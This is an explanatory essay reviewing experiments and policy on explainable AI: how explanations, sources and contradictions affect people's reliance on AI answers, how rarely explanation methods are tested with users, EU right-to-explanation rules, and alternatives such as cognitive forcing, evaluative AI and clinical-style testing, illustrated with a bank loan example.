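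Adding an explanation to a right answer increased the share of people who agreed with it from 67.2 to 78.2 percent. For wrong answers, agreement rose from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. (People agreed more with the wrong answers even without explanations, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) Confidence in wrong answers rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer fell from 65.3 percent without an explanation or sources to 27.6 percent when Theta gave an explanation.

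Participants hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated justifications at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong answers.

This experiment can't show that the mere presence of an explanation is enough to make people trust the AI, because the explanations contained facts and arguments that could persuade a careful reader. To test this, researchers need a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but has no useful content, such as "The application was refused because the system's analysis supported a refusal." If people trusted the AI as much with this sentence as with real reasons, the content of those reasons could not be responsible for the trust.

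Persuasive wording seems to matter less than one might fear. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations were similar in length, and the extremely persuasive ones included exaggerated and manipulative language.

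The researchers had registered three predictions, and the results did not bear them out:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More persuasive explanations lower accuracy | No significant difference between the groups |
| More persuasive explanations increase reliance on the AI | Reliance was significantly higher than with the prediction alone only for neutral explanations |
| More persuasive explanations make confidence a worse guide to accuracy | No evidence of a substantial difference |

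Participants may have found the extreme explanations unconvincing. They took longer to decide after reading them, perhaps because the exaggeration made some participants suspicious. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could see how often the AI was wrong. Kim's participants had no such feedback, and neither do most people who ask a chatbot a factual question.

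The persuasion study was too small to rule out modest harm. Among people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, 49 of 160 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of 160 among those who saw one of the two persuasive versions. This difference was not significant. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. People can therefore become unjustifiably confident even when nothing is trying to persuade them, as the students did in Cohen's first puzzle experiment.

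### Sources and contradictions as warnings

Some additions to an answer can make people more sceptical of it. Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta's answers came with three clickable sources. The first two columns below are their results. The last two are calculations of how many questions people would get right if the AI were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent column assumes people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

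| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall, AI right 50% | Correct overall, AI right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers, by ten points. When an explanation accompanied the sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone. Explanations still increased the total number of correct decisions, because they raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones. Whether explanations should accompany sources depends on how accurate the AI is, and on whether accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

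The benefit of sources is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who saw sources but didn't click. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

Sources can also create false confidence. People who saw a wrong answer with sources were more confident than those who saw the same answer without them (5.43 versus 4.92), and some wrote that just having sources made Theta more credible. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources. Such sources might not help people notice mistakes.

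Contradictions within an explanation were another warning sign. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 percent when it was consistent.

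These contradictions occurred naturally on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the result fits a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and often asked more questions when they noticed an inconsistency. One participant saw ChatGPT give two dates for Tesla's first car, checked the individual facts over three more exchanges, and reached the right answer.

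Readers can find a contradiction without knowing the subject or how the model works, but it is far from a reliable warning. About seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even though the text in front of them contradicted it, and a consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives them no such clue.

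## What is claimed for explainable AI, and how much has been tested on people?

Makers of explainable AI promise that it will help end users understand AI systems and know when to trust them, but they publish most of their methods without testing them on people. At major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, about one in five papers that introduced an explanation method included a user study. A 2025 keyword search found a much lower figure, 0.7 percent, but it didn't look for the phrase "user study". Many of the tests researchers do run are too easy to show whether people make better decisions.

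### Promises to end users

In 2017 DARPA, whose accuracy chart Rudin criticised, began a four-year programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal of enabling "end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA also promised to keep prediction accuracy high. It evidently expected some trade-off, because it planned a range of methods that would let developers choose how to balance performance and explainability.

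*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by the programme's manager, David Gunning, with Vorm and other colleagues, leaves the word "appropriately" out of the goal. It gives the goal as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI. They may only have been shortening it, but the two versions call for different tests. An explanation that persuades loan officers to accept every answer increases their trust but doesn't make it appropriate.

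The same ambiguity appears in policy documents. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, an essay by Jessica Newman, compares the goals of engineers, DARPA and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. One of the Royal Society's goals is to give users confidence that a system is effective. But explanations can raise confidence in wrong answers, as they did among Kim's participants. Newman also cites interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who said current techniques largely failed to meet users' expectations.

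Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) write in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that researchers who develop explanation methods claim to make AI more usable and effective for end users than a black box. Some papers treat a method as obviously explainable because its output is short or in ordinary language. But *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) describes LIME, a well-known method and one of the tools in Weber's fault-finding test, as better suited to developers than to end users, who may not follow its technical terms and mathematics.

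*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by one of DARPA's own teams, reports "a host of difficulties" in explaining very technical systems to users instead of developers. The team tested its explanations in a small game based on StarCraft II, measuring how people played alone, with an AI helper, and with the helper after seeing explanations. This design separates the benefit of the explanations from that of the helper, but players have also had more practice by the time they see the explanations.

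### What European law requires

The European Union gives people a legal right to an explanation of some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies only to fully automated decisions. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, Article 86 of the newer AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI's output. It could therefore apply when a loan officer refuses an application after reading the network's risk estimate.

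The *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made using most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, a bank that used such a system to decide on a loan owes the applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording doesn't mention faithfulness to the model's computation or require the bank to check that the applicant understood.

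*Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal, which would have postponed Chapter III of the act until 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems and let the Commission trigger the rules earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the final law sets fixed dates instead.

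The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX, so a delay to Chapter III doesn't automatically delay it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) defines these by reference to Article 6, which is in Chapter III. Applicants may therefore find it hard to use the right before December 2027, even if its date hasn't moved.

The act also requires companies to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to make or support decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for this duty. Until it applies, a rejected applicant may not know that the company used AI, and so may not know to ask about it.

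An explanation can be valuable to such a person because it reduces trust. Newman describes students in England who learned that a simple algorithm had based their exam grades partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They understood the system well enough to protest against it.

### The 0.7 percent figure

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They first looked for terms such as "explainable AI", then for terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and finally read the papers that had both:

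| | Papers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability terms in the title or abstract | 18,254 | 100% |
| Terms for human evaluation as well | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Included some form of human study | 128 | 0.70% |

They read only the 253 papers in the second row. They counted the other 18,001 as having no human study based only on the wording of their titles and abstracts. A paper that reported an experiment with hundreds of people could be counted among these if its abstract described the experiment in words they weren't looking for.

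The search could easily have missed human evidence, because it required "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It left out "user study" and "participants". For example, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies with nearly 300 people in total. Its abstract contains "XAI", the usual abbreviation for explainable AI, and mentions "two online experiments", but it has none of the required word pairs, so the search would have treated the paper as one without human evidence.

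The total of 18,254 is also too broad, because it includes any paper whose abstract mentions explainable AI, whether or not the paper claims to help anyone make decisions. A paper like Tolay's, which measured how long explanations take to compute, doesn't need participants. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific uses of explanations don't need user studies either. They believe such papers are a small minority but haven't counted them.

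They argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would have tested their methods on people. But Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences and found that 22 percent included a user study. That is about thirty times the share the search found, and it stayed roughly constant over the years. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.

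Only 23 percent of the user studies involved experts in the field where people would use the method. Those studies make up roughly 16 of the 312 papers, or about 5 percent.

Nauta and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for papers that propose new methods, but it covers only prominent conferences and ends in 2020, before most of the research on explanations from large language models. They also didn't check appendices, which may contain some user studies. The 0.7 percent figure is best treated as a minimum for a much broader collection of papers. Together, the two counts support the claim that most published explanation methods come without a test on people, but not that hardly anyone runs such tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found 97 papers with human evaluations from just five years, though it calls them "rather sparse".

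The papers that Suh and colleagues did read provide stronger evidence of a problem. Of the 237 on topic, 109 had no human study despite using words that suggested one. Some authors said their method was explainable by design, and others had only compared their method's output with labels people produced earlier.

The 128 human studies varied in quality. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Poor design can greatly affect the results, since the studies that Haag rated most at risk of bias also reported the largest benefits.

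Suh and colleagues compare the situation to medicine, where no company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials, but most method papers are closer to early laboratory work than to a finished drug. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who warn that testing on users too early can lead researchers to drop good ideas or promote bad ones. A developer can also produce thousands of slightly different explanations by changing a few settings, too many to test on people. It seems reasonable to start with automated tests, as long as somebody tests the method on loan officers before a bank relies on it. Neither count covers tests that companies run for themselves.

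### Tests that are too easy

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to guess what the AI will decide. Suppose a loan officer reads that a missed payment added 18 percentage points to an applicant's risk. She can probably guess that the AI will refuse the loan, but a correct guess doesn't show whether she could recognize a mistaken refusal.

Buçinca and colleagues compared this kind of test with a real decision. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals with advice from a simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time. In one experiment, 183 people guessed whether the AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations. Those who saw explanations were shown four similar meals as examples in one half of the session and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised in the other.

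| | Guessing the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that gave examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred examples in the guessing test but ingredient lists when they made the decision themselves, so a company that ran only the guessing test would have misjudged which explanations its users would prefer. The people making decisions corrected more of the AI's mistakes with examples, even though they preferred the lists. When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation worked about equally well. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

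Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People guessing the AI's answer must study the explanation, so they prefer the one that takes less thought, while people judging a meal can skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the examples, as in the guessing test. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

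The experiment also provides some evidence in favour of explanations. People were right 68 percent of the time with the AI's answer alone and 74 percent with an explanation, though someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75 percent. Only 19 people saw the answer alone, and the statistical test appears to treat each of their 24 answers as independent, which makes the gain look more certain than it is.

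Asking people whether they are satisfied can also hide a real difference between explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught online workers two chess tactics. When players made a wrong move in practice, an assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, and another got a placebo explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved new puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was:

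score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

A player who solved a two-move puzzle without mistakes would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48. The useful explanations led to significantly better test scores than the placebos. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the practice session, the assistant or the quality of its explanations, so researchers relying on a survey alone would have had no reason to choose the useful explanations.

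Shymanski and colleagues also claim that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied. Their data don't support this, because people who got no explanation were about as satisfied as the others. Players who got useful explanations also didn't do significantly better on the test than players who got none. Even the difference between useful and placebo explanations is uncertain, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. This excluded many of the players who struggled most.

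### What researchers measure without people

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed automated tests of explanations, or variants of them, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. They left out tests with people, so their review can't show how common those are.

Of the 41 groups, 18 directly measure faithfulness, and 3 more do so partly. The approach with the most publications, 119, compares an explanation with a known correct one. For example, researchers could invent loan files in which only missed payments lead to default, train a network on them, and check whether its feature attributions identify missed payments as the important feature. In another 75 publications, researchers change the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. Another 51 examine the size of the explanation.

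Twelve groups deal with plausibility, but even these estimate what people would find reasonable without asking anyone. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties they consider important, and found that papers introducing a method often tested only one or two of them. One of the properties tested most often was agreement with existing knowledge or beliefs, which an explanation can have without being faithful to the model.

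Automated tests can reject a bad method with little effort. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, found heatmaps that hardly changed when they randomised the network. But a good score doesn't mean that people will benefit. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps showed the model's bias, but clinicians still followed its wrong predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues add that few of these measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation. If a supplier told the bank that its attributions scored 0.8 for faithfulness, the bank wouldn't know whether that was good enough for its loan officers.

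## What has been proposed to reduce the costs or replace the explanation?

Researchers have proposed showing people fewer explanations, making them think before they see the AI's answer, giving them evidence instead of an answer, and testing AI systems thoroughly instead of explaining each decision. Showing fewer explanations saves computing time, but there is little evidence that it improves decisions. Making people think first reduces overreliance, but in the best-known experiment it didn't improve decisions overall. Evidence without a recommendation led to better decisions in one experiment but not in two later ones. Testing can establish that a system works, but only under the conditions tested.

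### Showing explanations less often

A system can limit explanations to some cases or give them only when someone asks. Sarkar argues that many AI systems don't need explanations, because most uses of AI have low stakes. In interviews and diary studies on media recommendations and search suggestions, people rarely wanted explanations, and reading one could take more effort than it was worth.

Explaining only one decision in 50 would cut Tolay's estimate of computing time for the random forest from 120 hours to 2.4. Developers would still have to build and maintain the whole tool, because they can't know in advance which decisions someone will ask about.

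The bank would save little if its loan officers nearly always asked. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age and education. One group of 64 also saw an AI's evidence for and against a high income, while another group of 91 had to click to see the same evidence. Neither group saw the AI's own estimate.

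Of the 91 people who had to click, 57 opened the evidence for every individual. They took 51.7 seconds per estimate on average, compared with 56.4 seconds for people who saw the evidence immediately. The button saved at most about five seconds per estimate, and that difference may be due to chance. The accuracy of the two groups did not differ significantly either. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates, which may have made them more curious about the evidence than a busy loan officer would be.

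The bank could instead explain only the decisions its network makes with low confidence. Suppose the network makes 900 of 1,000 decisions with high confidence and gets 45 of them wrong, and makes the other 100 with low confidence and gets 35 wrong. Explaining only those 100 takes a tenth of the computing and covers 35 of the 80 mistakes. But the loan officer gets no explanation for the other 45 mistakes, which are the ones she is least likely to suspect.

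Experiments have not found a clear benefit from adjusting explanations to the AI's confidence. The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people more cautious about uncertain answers, but no more accurate. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which participants always saw the explanation, but saw the AI's answer only when the AI was more likely to be right. This encouraged them to think for themselves, and they accepted fewer wrong answers.

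### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people reason about a decision before they can complete it. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. With AI, these steps are meant to stop people from accepting an answer only because the system seems competent in general.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think*, the experiment in which people replaced the ingredient of a meal that was highest in carbohydrates. In one design, people made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

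| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

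Forcing people to think hardly changed the overall result, so it must have made them slightly worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the accuracy on the other three quarters follows from the averages:

shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 percent

These figures are approximate, but they suggest that forcing mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another. A hospital might still want forcing if following bad advice harms patients more than ignoring good advice does.

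The experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed anything, because all three forcing designs included an explanation with the suggestion and no group saw the suggestion alone. A bank might get the same benefit by having its officers decide first and then showing them only the network's answer.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, ratings with and without forcing did not differ significantly for trust (3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, on a five-point scale) or for willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78). People did find the forcing designs more complex.

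The evidence for the claim about ratings is mostly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This could mean that trusting people follow bad advice more often, whatever the system's design.

The clearest dislike of forcing came from people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In this half of the sample, forcing cut agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77 to 57 percent, but significantly lowered trust and willingness to use the system. In the other half, agreement with wrong choices fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be chance, and the ratings did not change significantly. The researchers worry that forcing may widen the gap between the groups, since people who enjoy mental work were already better at the task.

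Forcing also takes time. If a loan officer handles 100 applications a day, waiting 30 seconds for each answer adds up to 50 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the few decisions it is likely to improve substantially, but the system would then have to predict which decisions those are.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a language model that presents a plan along with its draft. If the model were writing a credit report for the bank, its plan might be to summarise the applicant's income, list her debts and then recommend a decision. An officer could be asked what the plan assumes, perhaps that her income is stable, or how the report would change if one step were different.

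In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with such a model. Each person answered questions about the plan's assumptions, what-if questions, both, or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The researchers conclude that combining the two may be useless or even harmful.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

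Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that giving people a recommendation is part of the problem, because they tend to fixate on it. An ordinary explanation makes this worse by giving reasons only for that answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person.

His example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions, which narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows her that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

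Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. The finding is a good reason to show people contrary evidence, but a system could do that and still give a recommendation.

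Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates the evidence with this formula:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if the option is true) ÷ P(fact, if it is false) ]

Suppose 40 percent of the bank's defaulters had missed a payment before they got their loan, and 10 percent of the borrowers who repaid had. A missed payment then has a weight of log(0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 1.39 in favour of default. If 10 percent of defaulters and 25 percent of those who repaid had held the same job for ten years, a long-held job has a weight of log(0.10 ÷ 0.25) = −0.92, so it counts against default.

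The weights for repayment are the same numbers with the signs reversed. When there are only two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the display gives an officer no more information than the evidence for and against a single answer would. The main difference is that the display omits the recommendation, which she can often work out by adding up the weights. With three or more options, the display can give her new information, such as that a fact supports two of them about equally.

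Le and colleagues tested the method with 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between the probability people gave and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

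| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence for every price made significantly better judgements than either of the other groups and took no longer. But the AI was wrong on half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people disagree with it. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6 points. For an AI with accuracy p, the two effects cancel out when:

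20.6 × (1 − p) = 6.6 × p, so p ≈ 0.76

If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the new display would make them reject more right answers than wrong ones. The true break-even point is probably below 76 percent, because someone who rejects one wrong price may choose another wrong price.

Evidence shown without a recommendation can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. In a follow-up study in which people explained their choices, everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high. If the AI has misjudged a case, its evidence is likely to be misleading too.

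Le and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the AI's answer. Kornowicz did, and his results were less encouraging. These are the average scores and times for all 375 participants:

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| AI's answer alone | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence alone | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| AI's answer and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

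Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative group would do best, but it had the worst average score, not much better than the 0.25 people would get by answering 50 percent every time. The differences in score were not significant, and each person made only four estimates, so this doesn't show that evaluative AI does harm. People did take significantly longer with it than with the AI's answer alone. The test was also hard on Miller's idea, because there were only two options and the AI, with a score of 0.178, was only slightly better than people working alone.

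In the most recent test, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. They use two measures from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate) ]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. For example, two loan officers might check applications for fraud. One catches 70 percent of the fraudulent applications and wrongly accuses 10 percent of the honest applicants. The other catches 90 percent and wrongly accuses 30 percent. Both have a sensitivity of 1.81, and if half the applications are fraudulent, both are right 80 percent of the time. But their thresholds are 0.38 and −0.38, and the second officer is three times as likely to accuse an honest applicant.

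Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold was 0.19 lower for people who got a recommendation than for people without AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI.

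Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't clear that it was harmful. The baseline threshold was 1.16, far above the neutral value of zero, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. The recommendations made them somewhat less reluctant. This could be an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, though it would be dangerous in a task where a false accusation is worse. Benk and Miller also claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were laypeople who differed in how much they knew about the task.

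People who explored the evidence took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. Le and colleagues found no such delay, probably because all their groups had evidence to read. Miller expects his approach to take more mental effort and concedes that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider.

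The evidence for evaluative AI is limited. Miller co-wrote the two studies that favour it, and the independent study found no benefit. Evaluative AI also still uses explanation software. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for instance, presents a tool for skin-cancer images that uses concept-based explanations to produce evidence for or against each diagnosis.

### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown they work, even though nobody knows how. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine can treat AI in the same way, so a system that has passed rigorous tests may not need to explain each case. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, discuss a similar argument by McCoy and colleagues from 2021. They also describe a narrower objection by Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept that explanations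 can help people study a model as a whole but argue that, for a single patient, doctors too often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and have to rely on intuition.

At the bank, testing would mean giving the network's answers to a random half of the loan officers and comparing their results with those of the other half. Before that, the bank would measure the network's own accuracy on loans whose outcomes it knows. To estimate an accuracy of about 90 percent to within one percentage point, it needs roughly:

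1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,460 loans

It needs as many again for each group of applicants it wants to check separately, such as self-employed people.

A test with real users can reveal costs that a test on stored records would miss. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Those with the tool spent longer on each visit, especially when it raised more alerts. All 36 who answered a survey said that it improved the quality of care, but 37 percent of the group didn't answer, and clinicians' opinions can't show that patients did better. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) want researchers to measure more than trust, reliance and accuracy, and to study in realistic settings whether such tools bring any clinical benefit.

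Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace testing, but they think hospitals need both. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated. An explanation might reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs. They say an AI system is more like an x-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate, and those specialists need to know something about how the machine works to recognise when it fails.

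They mainly argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of human control. An AI system can quickly reach many patients, treat some groups unfairly, or become unreliable when its input data change. If clinicians can't understand why a system gives an answer, they may merely carry out its instructions.

An invented example shows how a system can fail after passing its tests. Suppose the bank's network is right about 95 percent of salaried applicants and 70 percent of self-employed ones, and that neither figure ever changes. The bank then starts to attract more self-employed people:

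| | Salaried | Self-employed | Network's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During testing | 90% | 10% | 92.5% |
| Two years later | 60% | 40% | 85.0% |

The network makes twice as many mistakes as before, although nothing in it has changed. Explanations of individual decisions probably wouldn't reveal this, because each one could look as reasonable as before. The bank would do better to track the share of self-employed applicants and the accuracy for each group. Even so, it might not notice the extra defaults for years.

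Explanations are more useful when a change in the input data gives obviously absurd results. If a new application form asked for monthly instead of yearly income, the network would treat nearly everyone as poor. A loan officer who saw low income given as the main reason for refusing a surgeon might report the fault the same day. A simple alarm on average income would also catch it, but only if somebody had thought to set one.

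Cinà and colleagues expect individual users to help detect problems in this way, particularly with records, where a value such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. They think detecting problems is harder with images, because a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't tell whether the AI recognised a kidney. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports their doubts about images, since the heatmaps did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. Cinà and colleagues offer no comparable experiment showing that clinicians notice such faults in records.

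The network's confidence isn't a dependable warning either. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, which found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data. This also counts against explaining only the cases where a model's confidence is low, because its confidence may be high for an applicant unlike any in its training data.

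### Which costs remain

The proposals differ most in how much time they take and what they do for users:

| | Accuracy of the model | Time to build and run | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer explanations | Unchanged | Less computing, about the same development | No clear improvement in decisions |
| Thinking first | Unchanged | Extra time for each decision | Less overreliance, no better overall |
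| Evidence for each option | May need a simpler model | Evidence for every option, often slower decisions | Mixed results |
| Testing alone | Free to use the most accurate model | No explanation software, but trials and monitoring | Benefit measured directly, no reasons given |

Presenting evidence for each option is the only proposal that might make the model itself less accurate. Le and colleagues calculated the weights of that evidence with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats every input as independent of the others. They say the method works with other models that produce probabilities, but they didn't test it on a large network.

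Where people still see explanations, a trained explainer can cut the time needed to compute them. An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation software. With selective automation, loan officers would no longer have to make the easier decisions.

Testing is the only one of the four proposals that lets the bank do without explanation software, but it doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision. Even if tests show that the network is right about 92.5 percent of applicants, it may have been wrong about her.
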